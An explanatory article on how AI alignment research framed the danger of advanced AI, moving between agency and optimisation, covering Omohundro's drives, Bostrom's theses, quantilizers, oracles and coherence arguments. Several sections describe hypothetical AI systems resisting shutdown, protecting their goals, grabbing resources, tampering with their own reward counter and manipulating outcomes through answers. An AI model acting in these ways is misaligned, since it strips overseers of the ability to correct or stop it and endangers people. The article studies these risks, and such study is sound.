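# Agency or Optimisation: How AI Alignment Research Changed Its Account of the Danger

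## What agency and optimisation mean, and why the difference matters

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers fear that a very capable system could cause great and perhaps irreversible harm without anyone intending it, and their explanations of how this might happen have relied on two ideas, agency and optimisation. Agency means that a system has a goal and chooses its actions to reach it. The danger is then that the system pursues a goal people do not share, and does so too skilfully for them to resist. Optimisation means a push towards whatever ranks high by some standard. If the standard is slightly wrong, a strong enough push can do damage whether or not anything in the system has a goal.

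From 2007 until about 2016, most writing on AI risk described the danger as an agent. From about 2017, a growing body of work described the danger mainly in terms of optimisation. In 2025 and 2026, after AI agents came into wide use, agency became central to the debate again. Researchers disagree about how large the change was, and some deny that it happened. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the same few words mean different things in different papers.

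### Agents and their goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. A taxi driver is an agent in this sense, because the driver watches the road, has a destination, and takes another street when the usual one is closed. On this account, a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how far it directs its behaviour at goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. In the paper's example, someone with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

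No definition of agency is generally accepted. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, doesn't choose among the candidates and instead gives a loose description. An agentic system can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how, it affects the world with little human mediation, and it acts "as if" it were pursuing an objective. The words "as if" leave open whether the system has an objective internally. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that books the wrong flight, where even the operator will ask what it was trying to do. An agent, then, is a system that people can usefully describe as choosing actions to reach goals. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the same drone can deliver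 a pizza or a bomb, so it matters a great deal which goals an agent has.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around an outcome and adapts when something gets in the way. A commuter who misses the bus and calls a taxi shows more of it than one who waits at the stop all morning. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, words it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. It is easy to confuse with competence, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a measure that keeps the two apart:

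goal-directedness = (actual performance − baseline performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − baseline performance)

The baseline is what a system would achieve without using its capabilities. Suppose random behaviour yields a tower of 2 blocks, full use of the system's skills would yield 10, and the system builds 6. Its goal-directedness on the task is (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.5. A clumsy system that builds a tower of 5 blocks, the most its skills allow, scores 1.

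Much of the early theory concerns an idealised agent called the expected utility maximiser. It gives every outcome a number, called a utility, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome under a given action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving it scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the maximiser carries it. At 10 per cent, leaving it scores 9, so the maximiser leaves it at home. People sometimes reason like this, but the idealised agent does so for every decision and never settles for an action that is merely good enough. Real agents need not be like that, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many plans are usually good enough.

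### Optimisation, and how to count it

Optimisation is a broader concept than agency. It covers any process that pushes a system, or the world, towards a small set of states that rank high by some standard. Someone who repacks a suitcase until everything fits is optimising, and so is natural selection, even though it has no mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, begins with a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its atoms, a vanishingly small fraction would make a car of any kind, so whatever produced the Corolla hit a tiny target in an enormous space. To quantify this, rank all the possible outcomes and find the proportion that do at least as well as the one the process reached. That proportion, p, is the chance that a random try would do as well. The optimisation power, in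 bits, is

log₂(1/p)

Each extra bit of optimisation halves the size of the target. The chance of hitting a one-bit target by luck is one in two, the same as a coin landing heads, and for a 20-bit target it is about one in a million.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects for a high score. A recommender system, the software that chooses which video a website shows next, might score videos by the clicks they attract. If it picks the best of 10 videos, a random pick would do as well one time in ten, so the pressure is log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. If it picks the best of 10 million, the pressure is 23.3 bits. The software needs no new ability or purpose for this 20-bit increase.

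Clicks, however, are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, in this case a video worth watching. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people or machines optimise it strongly. Exam results, for example, are a fairly good measure of what children have learned until school budgets depend on them. Teachers then drill pupils on past papers, and results rise without much extra learning.

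The recommender shows why the amount of pressure matters, because the same flaw in a scoring rule is more likely to affect the result when the search is larger. Suppose one video in a million has a fraudulent title that draws more clicks than any honest title can. Only about one in 100,000 batches of 10 videos will contain such a video, so the flaw will rarely affect which video scores highest. A batch of 10 million will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 20,000, so the top-scoring video is almost certain to be a fraud.

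Strong selection does not always ruin a proxy. If each score is instead the video's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, the best-scoring of 10 videos will be, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean in true quality, and the best-scoring of 10 million nearly four. Selecting harder still finds better videos, although the score overstates the winner's quality by more and more. The damage in the fraud case came from errors much larger than any real difference in quality. The harm from strong selection therefore depends on the kind of errors the proxy has. Researchers later sorted proxy failures into four kinds.

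The measure needs a ranking of outcomes, and anything looks optimised if one can choose the ranking freely. Any string of 30 coin tosses is a one-in-a-billion success for someone who wanted exactly that string. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up from the same year, Yudkowsky answers that we should speak of optimisation only if supposing a goal shortens the description of what happens, which it doesn't for a coin that always lands heads. The measure also needs a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls this the default distribution and allows two readings of it, as what one expects if nobody acts or what one expects from some default action. If editors have already thrown out most of the bad videos, the same final choice counts for fewer bits. The formula also ignores the resources used, so that, as one reader of the 2008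 essay objected, the "best" method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's own suggestion was to divide by those resources, which gives his definition of intelligence as efficient optimisation. He conceded that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, though for the recommender one can count the videos.

### Where the optimisation takes place

When people say that an AI system "optimises" something, they may be describing its training, a computation inside the trained model, or its effect on the world.

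In training, a learning algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters to improve its score on some objective. This is a search through possible models, but the resulting model does not necessarily search for anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would, though the cap runs no search. Most image classifiers are similar, because training has reduced their error rate but they simply map pictures to labels. The paper reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside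 it. A trained model could be an optimiser in this sense, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by how a whole physical system behaves, including its surroundings, rather than by its training history or internal machinery. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points and recovers when something disturbs it. A construction site with builders passes this test, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Billiard balls in motion fail it, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes only weakly, since a barrier on the slope is enough to stop it. If the system also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball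 to the bottom, it can cope with the barrier too. Flint's category is broader than agents, since it includes trees, which are not goal-directed agents, but it excludes some AI systems, such as a network that identifies faces in images.

Whether a tree counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. Natural selection shaped the tree, as training shapes a model. It is not an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because plants merely carry out routines that evolution selected in advance. It is one under Flint's definition, because it keeps growing upwards after someone strips off a piece of bark. Humans also evolved, but their brains do search among plans, and for goals other than the reproductive success that evolution selected for. Some people, for example, decide not to have children.

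A chess program searches internally, so it counts as an optimiser even in the strict sense. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, points out that it optimises in two ways. It is selecting while it examines possible moves, because it can easily try an option, evaluate it and discard it. In the game itself it is controlling, like a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight path and cannot take back a turn. Success at selection does not guarantee success at control, because the search relies on a model of the world that may be inaccurate. Demski objects to a definition that covers only selection, since it leaves out things that steer towards an outcome without searching for it, such as thermostats, plants and perhaps some powerful AI systems.

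A market optimises at more than one level, and no one has to aim for the overall result. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer process, in which bankruptcy removes firms that fail, and faster inner ones, in which firms plan by whatever measures they have adopted. Those measures may be mistaken, and bankruptcy corrects them only late, by eliminating the firm.

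### What hangs on the choice

If agency is the source of danger, it helps to build systems without goals. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain observations and estimate how probable various answers are, without acting on the world. For systems that do act, they suggest reducing agency through narrower knowledge, fewer permitted actions and shorter planning horizons. They acknowledge that a user could turn the non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

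If the danger comes from optimisation, a system without goals may still be unsafe. The recommender is a small-scale example, since it ends up promoting frauds and has no agency to remove. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, describes a larger danger in a thought experiment. A text predictor with no wants and no lasting memory is asked for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, and it replies with a short program that would query the model for ideas and then carry them out. The program is a good answer, and Veedrac holds that a strong enough search for good answers will reach dangerous ones even without a motive. No experiment supports this argument, and it assumes a predictor far stronger than those of its time.

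On this view, the remedies are better targets and weaker pressure. For the recommender, a better target might be whether viewers are still glad an hour later that they watched. Weaker pressure might mean choosing at random from the thousand highest scorers, which gives up 10 of the 23.3 bits and makes it far less likely that one of the ten frauds is chosen.

In practice the two diagnoses overlap. Bengio and colleagues cite Goodhart's law among their reasons to fear agents, and Scientist AI depends on a well-chosen target as much as on the absence of goals. Its training objective is meant to have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the truth rather than to a loophole in the objective. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, treats an agent as a special type of optimisation process, one that is especially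 dangerous because it is "trying" to bring about its changes, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. Veedrac also expects any final catastrophe to come through agents. The remaining dispute is over which property researchers should study and restrain first, and whether restraining agency would be enough.

AI alignment research used the ideas of agency and optimisation from the start, and what changed later was how much it emphasised each. Yudkowsky (2008) called the notion of a "powerful optimization process" necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) described a pervasive assumption in the AI-risk writing he had read on entering the field, that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. The early literature thus defined intelligence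 as optimisation but mostly pictured the optimiser as an agent.

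## 2007 to 2016: the unbounded maximiser as the picture of the danger

One of the founding thought experiments has no agent in it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines someone in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their mother trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device whose tiny time machine resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails only 1 per cent, a fair coin will land tails 99 times in 100. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

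If the user rules out explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so the user doesn't think to forbid that or countless other bad ways of getting her out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in May 2024, he objects to readers who take the essay as a claim that AI could not understand human values. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify what a system should value.

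The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, which is meant to steer the pump away from results the user would hate. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. The selection favours futures in which nobody presses the button, including those in which the user dies first. An outside observer might think the machine was defending itself, but it has no wish to survive.

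In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the general idea of an optimisation process to a similar device in an unfinished science-fiction story. Human intelligence and natural selection had looked like opposites, but the device was a third case, and all three squeezed the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Yudkowsky calls a goal "a mentalistic object" and presents the new idea as a way to do without it. Yet within a few paragraphs the essay returns to an agent, the expected utility maximiser, which takes in sensory information, uses a model to link possible actions to outcomes, and ranks the outcomes with a utility function.

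A reader called Roko objected in the comments that not every mind is a utility maximiser, citing a program that alternates forever between two states, A and B. No ranking of A against B explains what it does. Another reader replied that a utility function over whole histories can explain it, by scoring alternation as 1 and everything else as 0. Roko answered that every agent is then trivially a maximiser, so the description has no content. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected utility maximisers but stood by the insight. Modelling an AI as a maximising agent was also conventional at the time. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a trend across AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents that maximise expected value.

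### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent of this kind could be dangerous even if its goal were harmless. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The argument is easiest to follow in the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which applies it to a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

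The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, including changes to itself. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. But a careless change might alter its goal, and everything it did afterwards would serve the wrong goal. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before making changes, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions keep to them.

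Real systems have several goals, which can conflict. If the chess robot should also play draughts, it needs a way to weigh the two games against each other, and Omohundro uses the utility function from economics. He presents the expected utility theorem as showing that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Evolution and economic competition remove only the irrationalities that rivals are currently exploiting. A self-improving machine could look for all its irrationalities in advance and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

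The other drives follow from there. The robot will protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would play less chess. It will try to stop people switching it off, because it cannot play while it is off. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. Its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

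Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system might delete part of its utility function if the function takes up too much storage, or adopt a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, and make that desire known to deter others. The wording of the goal also matters. If the robot's utility is the number in an internal register of games won, its best strategy is to increase that number directly instead of playing chess.

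The step that relies on economics is the easiest to question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own version of the argument came four years later, pointed out that an agent loses little through incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. But the drive towards self-protection doesn't need this step. It needs only an agent that can plan and a goal that extends into the future. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to roughly these two conditions. He also recalls that audience members at earlier lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted objections.

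*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to protect its off switch. This is correct for a program that searches only through board positions, but Omohundro's robot plans over actions in the physical world, so the objection does not apply to it directly. The objection does show that the drives depend on what a system can represent and plan over, as well as on how intelligent it is.

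### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

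Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent mind need not recognise what is good or be moved to pursue it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would support this conclusion, but Bostrom does not rely on it. A strong existing desire could override whatever motivation moral beliefs supply, or a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

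Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis has limits. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible and does not establish which goals developers would produce, though Bostrom thinks a simple goal such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human values.

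The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Yudkowsky had used a similar idea in *Optimization*, where someone finds superconducting cables in alien machinery. The finder can tell that the cables are a good way to carry electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns because failing to would interfere with their other plans, though few have a drive to do it.

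Bostrom combines the theses to argue that a superintelligent agent might have a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as computing digits of pi, and would often still have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans are made of usable matter and might also threaten it. The agent might cooperate while that served its goal, but once it expected to compute more digits of pi by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

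The strength of these reasons depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom notes that an agent may gain too little from further expansion to justify the resources it would use, either because it lacks efficient technology or because it competes with equally powerful agents. The argument implies catastrophe only if the agent is very powerful and continues to have a use for more resources.

### Open-ended goals and endless checking

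An agent with an open-ended goal always has a use for more resources. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it can always make another. People often stop acquiring things when the extra benefit is no longer worth the effort. Bostrom argues that for an advanced agent the effort would keep falling too, because a single self-replicating space probe could start a process that eventually colonised much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources for computing and defence.

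Bostrom explains in a footnote why giving the agent a limited goal, such as making 32 paperclips, may not be enough. The agent can never be completely certain that it has made 32 paperclips to the right specification, so it can always raise the probability of success a little by checking again. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the initial chance of a mistake is one in 100, and each round of inspection and repair removes 99 per cent of the remaining risk. The first round adds 0.0099 to expected utility and the second adds 0.000099. The gains keep shrinking rapidly, but each round still adds more than stopping, which adds nothing.

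Bostrom returned to this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter, gives a version with ten paperclips. Burden et al. describe a version in which the AI must make a million paperclips and then shut down, which gives it an incentive to turn the whole planet into a machine for counting them.

The argument assumes that checking doesn't reduce the agent's utility, as Bostrom says. If each round of checking lowered it by 0.001, the agent in the example above would do one round and stop. But the designers would then have to define a penalty that covered every kind of side effect they cared about, which brings back the problem of the burning building. Limiting the paperclip goal doesn't limit the agent's effort, and later proposals for weaker optimisation tried to limit that effort directly.

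### Tool AI and oracles

Others wondered whether an advanced AI had to be an agent. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critical review of the organisation Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. In his description, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car.

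Yudkowsky replied the next month, arguing that a version of Google Maps for general planning would need four components that nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user valued, predict the consequences of actions, select a plan from an enormous number of possibilities, and explain that plan to the user. Drivers can judge a route because they already know what matters about it and can see the roads on the screen, but users could not check a plan to reorganise an economy in the same way. The explanation would have to leave out almost every consequence, and choosing which ones to mention requires much of the knowledge of human values that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

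Karnofsky proposed a system that would search for the highest-scoring action but not carry it out. Yudkowsky's reply was largely about the search, so the dispute over agency was also partly about whether people could safely rely on the output of a powerful search.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made this point with a laboratory result. Researchers had used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One circuit it produced worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers. The search had no goals of its own and the result was harmless, but the circuit exploited a feature of the laboratory that the designers had not considered. Bostrom also suggested that a sufficiently sophisticated search might plan how to manage its own computing resources and so begin to look like an agent.

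An oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, raised the same difficulties. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways to confine such a system and control its motives, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through its answers because people act on them. For example, an oracle scored on whether its predictions come true could predict a bank run and thereby cause one.

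Armstrong and O'Rorke later proposed a remedy for this case in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The system occasionally hides a randomly chosen answer from everyone and scores it against what then happens. Only hidden answers count towards the oracle's score, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. The method works only for questions whose answers people can check later without having read them first. People could use it to forecast a share price, but not to judge a plan whose results appear only if somebody carries it out.

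### Attempts to weaken the optimisation

The other approach was to keep the agent and limit how hard it optimised. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets some threshold instead of looking for the best. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, examined this idea in *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers* (2011). Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and accepts an expected utility of 9. A 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips meets the threshold, so the agent has no need to keep counting.

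But a satisficer may also be able to rewrite itself or build another agent. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well by that measure, except in special cases, such as when others punish it for being a maximiser. Becoming a maximiser is therefore often an easy way to pass the threshold. Armstrong shows that the threshold allows this dangerous option, but his title slightly overstates the argument, because a satisficer is indifferent between all the options that pass.

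In *Siren Worlds and the Perils of Over-Optimised Search* (2014), Armstrong considered people searching through possible futures and judging each by a limited set of criteria. Some futures would be good, but others would only look good on those criteria. Armstrong called a future a siren world if something had designed it to look attractive while hiding how bad it was. As the search becomes more extensive, worlds built for appearance can crowd out good ones at the top of the ranking. Armstrong suggested accepting a future that met a realistic standard instead of searching for the most impressive one.

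Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, turned this kind of restraint into a rule with a mathematical guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designers start with a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to plans and which they believe is fairly safe. It might consist of the plans a human professional would choose, for example. They then rank the plans by expected utility. A maximiser takes the top plan, while a quantilizer set to 1 per cent keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up 1 per cent of the base probability and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. In the earlier recommender example, choosing at random from the thousand highest-scoring of ten million videos is quantilization at 0.01 per cent.

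When the quantilizer discards 99 per cent of the probability and scales up the rest, the probability of any remaining plan rises by a factor of 100. No plan's probability can rise by more. If q is the fraction it keeps, then

chance of disaster under the quantilizer ≤ chance of disaster under the base distribution ÷ q

If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in 10,000. For example, if there are a million equally likely plans and exactly one is disastrous, the top 1 per cent contains 10,000 plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, the quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Otherwise, it never chooses it. A maximiser would be certain to choose the disastrous plan if that plan had the highest score.

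The main attraction of the bound is that the designers do not need to know what the disaster would look like. The same reasoning bounds average harm as well as the probability of a single disaster. Taylor also proved that if the designers know only the average harm of the base distribution, and not which plans cause it, no other rule achieves more expected utility with the same guarantee.

The guarantee requires a safe base distribution, and it weakens as the task becomes harder. If only one plan in ten million would succeed, the designers must set q at about one in ten million to have a good chance of finding it. The upper limit on the chance of disaster is then 10, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. An agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, has about a 63 per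 cent chance of at least one disaster. A version of Armstrong's problem also remains, because one of the high-ranking plans might be to build a maximiser. The bound keeps this unlikely only if the base distribution rarely includes such a plan.

### The research agendas of 2014 and 2016

By then Yudkowsky's institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In its 2014 technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked what theory would be needed to make a highly capable agent reliable. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent is separate from its environment and has unlimited time to think, but a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. It needs to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to prove, and to decide whether to trust a more capable successor whose actions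 it cannot predict in detail.

Another part of the agenda concerned how to specify an agent's values. The agent might learn them from people, but its goal would also have to remain meaningful as its understanding of the world changed. For example, if its goal were to produce diamond, and its designers had defined diamond in terms of indivisible carbon atoms, it would need to work out what to pursue after learning that atoms have parts.

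The agenda also covered corrigibility, meaning that an agent does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it. Burden et al. describe a problem that Soares and colleagues found with giving an agent a shutdown button. The agent resists shutdown if it assigns shutdown too little utility, and tries to make the operators press the button if it assigns too much. If the designers make the agent indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown whenever the outcome is not among the best. This is a precise form of Omohundro's self-protection problem, and adjusting the utility of shutdown does not solve it.

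MIRI's 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, moved closer to the methods then in use. Some of its eight topics concerned learning from people, such as detecting when the training data leave an instruction ambiguous, imitating human behaviour reliably, helping overseers evaluate a system more capable than themselves, and learning concepts conservatively enough to exclude strange borderline cases. Another topic was how to give a system goals about the state of the world rather than its own sensor readings, much like Omohundro's distinction between winning at chess and increasing the number in a register.

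The remaining topics were measures of a system's side effects, ways to remove its incentives to protect itself and acquire resources, and "mild optimisation", which means pursuing a goal without trying too hard. The agenda discussed quantilizers as a partial answer to the problem of mild optimisation.

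## 2016 to 2020: doubts about the single goal-driven agent

In its agendas, MIRI dealt mostly with how to make a powerful agent safe, and largely assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent with a goal. One reason for this assumption was what researchers came to call the coherence argument, which Omohundro had borrowed from economics. From 2018, some researchers challenged that argument. Others asked whether developers needed to build such agents at all, and whether one system was likely to pull far ahead of all the others.

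### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will always pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pence. It gives a trader the apple and a penny for a cherry, then the cherry and a penny for a banana, and then the banana and a penny for the original apple. It now has the apple and 97 pence. Economists call this cycle of trades a money pump, and after 33 rounds the agent has the apple and one penny.

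An agent that ranks the three fruits in a fixed order is safe from this trader, who would eventually have to offer it a fruit it likes less. The ban on circular preferences is one of four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The other conditions are that the agent can compare any two options (completeness), that its preference between two gambles does not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both (independence), and that any outcome, however good or bad, can be balanced against the others by adjusting the probabilities (continuity). An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Defenders of the coherence argument use stories like the fruit trades to support the other conditions too.

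The argument's next step is that people should not expect to catch a far more intelligent AI in a mistake of this kind, because the AI would have noticed it first. The AI would therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function is catastrophic, the danger seems to follow from intelligence alone.

### Shah's objection

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that coherence arguments prove far less than they appear to. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply by Ronny Fernandez, reduces the objection to two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

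To see why the first premise is true, take a robot that does nothing but twitch. For every possible history h of what the robot has observed and done, note which action it would take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step and nothing could score higher, so it is a perfect maximiser of U. By the same reasoning, a person, a thermostat or a rock is a perfect maximiser of some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this, because an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. Roko had made the same criticism of maximisers in 2008, and Shah turned it into an objection to the case for AI risk.

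The construction needs a change if the robot can break down. Suppose its routine will destroy it at the tenth step. Departing from the routine once would lose it one point but might let it survive to collect hundreds more, so the routine no longer gets the highest score. U must therefore give zero for every step after the first departure. This detail distinguishes a random number generator wired to some motors, which has no stake in its own survival, from a similar-looking agent that tries to maximise its lifetime total of twitches and so has all of Omohundro's reasons to resist being switched off.

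Shah later illustrated the problem in a second way. In a world without uncertainty, an AI would have no use for probabilities, and little would remain of the theorem except the ban on cyclic preferences, so that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An AI that wanted to take over would presumably be just as dangerous in that world, but nobody could infer a takeover from this rule. An agent that most prefers its own shutdown can satisfy it too.

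Shah did not conclude that AI was safe, because he thought developers would probably build goal-directed systems for their usefulness. But that is a prediction about what people will do, and evidence can count against it. Omohundro's argument did not show that AI systems would have goals either, since his paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals and derived the drives from that definition.

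### Attempts to repair the argument

Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. That connection might be simplicity. If a robot makes a million random twitches, a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches takes as long to write down as the twitches do, so it explains nothing. A chess program's moves over a million games would also fill a long list, but "win" and the rules of chess fit on a page and help predict its moves in new positions. Yudkowsky had used a similar test in 2008 to decide what counts as optimisation. A simple goal is not necessarily dangerous, since "always do nothing" is also very simple.

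Another repair requires the utility function to depend only on the current state of the world, such as the fruit and money the agent now holds, and not on how the agent got them. For an agent that values money, an apple and 97 pence is then worse than an apple and 100 pence, so the round of trades is a loss. Shah's function U breaks this restriction because it depends on past actions. The agent must also prefer some states to others, because a utility function that ranked all states equally would still fit any behaviour.

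Restricting an AI's preferences to snapshots of the world restores much of the original argument, but the restriction needs a separate justification. People also care about histories, such as whether a neighbour inherited a house or stole it, and the theorem allows an AI to do the same.

The best available reason comes from training. When developers use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward, they usually reward results. A strategy that trades in circles and loses a penny on each trade earns less than one that makes no trades, so a preference for circular trading is possible but unlikely to survive training. This reply seems right, but it relies mostly on the rewards and very little on the theorem. It also makes the conclusion depend on how developers train a system, which they can change.

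In 2021 Grace argued against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness, even if they do not guarantee it. An agent that pursues some goals but has habits that get in their way has a reason to drop the habits. But it may be unclear what such an agent should change. If it pays for a series of fruit trades and ends up with the fruit it started with, it still saw each trade as an improvement, and it could as easily decide that the trades were worth the money. Grace compares it to an airline passenger who pays for a return flight, and who also ends up back at the start with less money but doesn't mind.

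The philosopher Elliott Thornley later disputed the mathematics itself, arguing in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the "coherence theorems" writers on AI safety often refer to do not exist. These theorems are supposed to show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, as refusing the fruit trades does. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern derives a utility function from the four conditions, but it does not prove that an agent which breaks one of them will lose by it.

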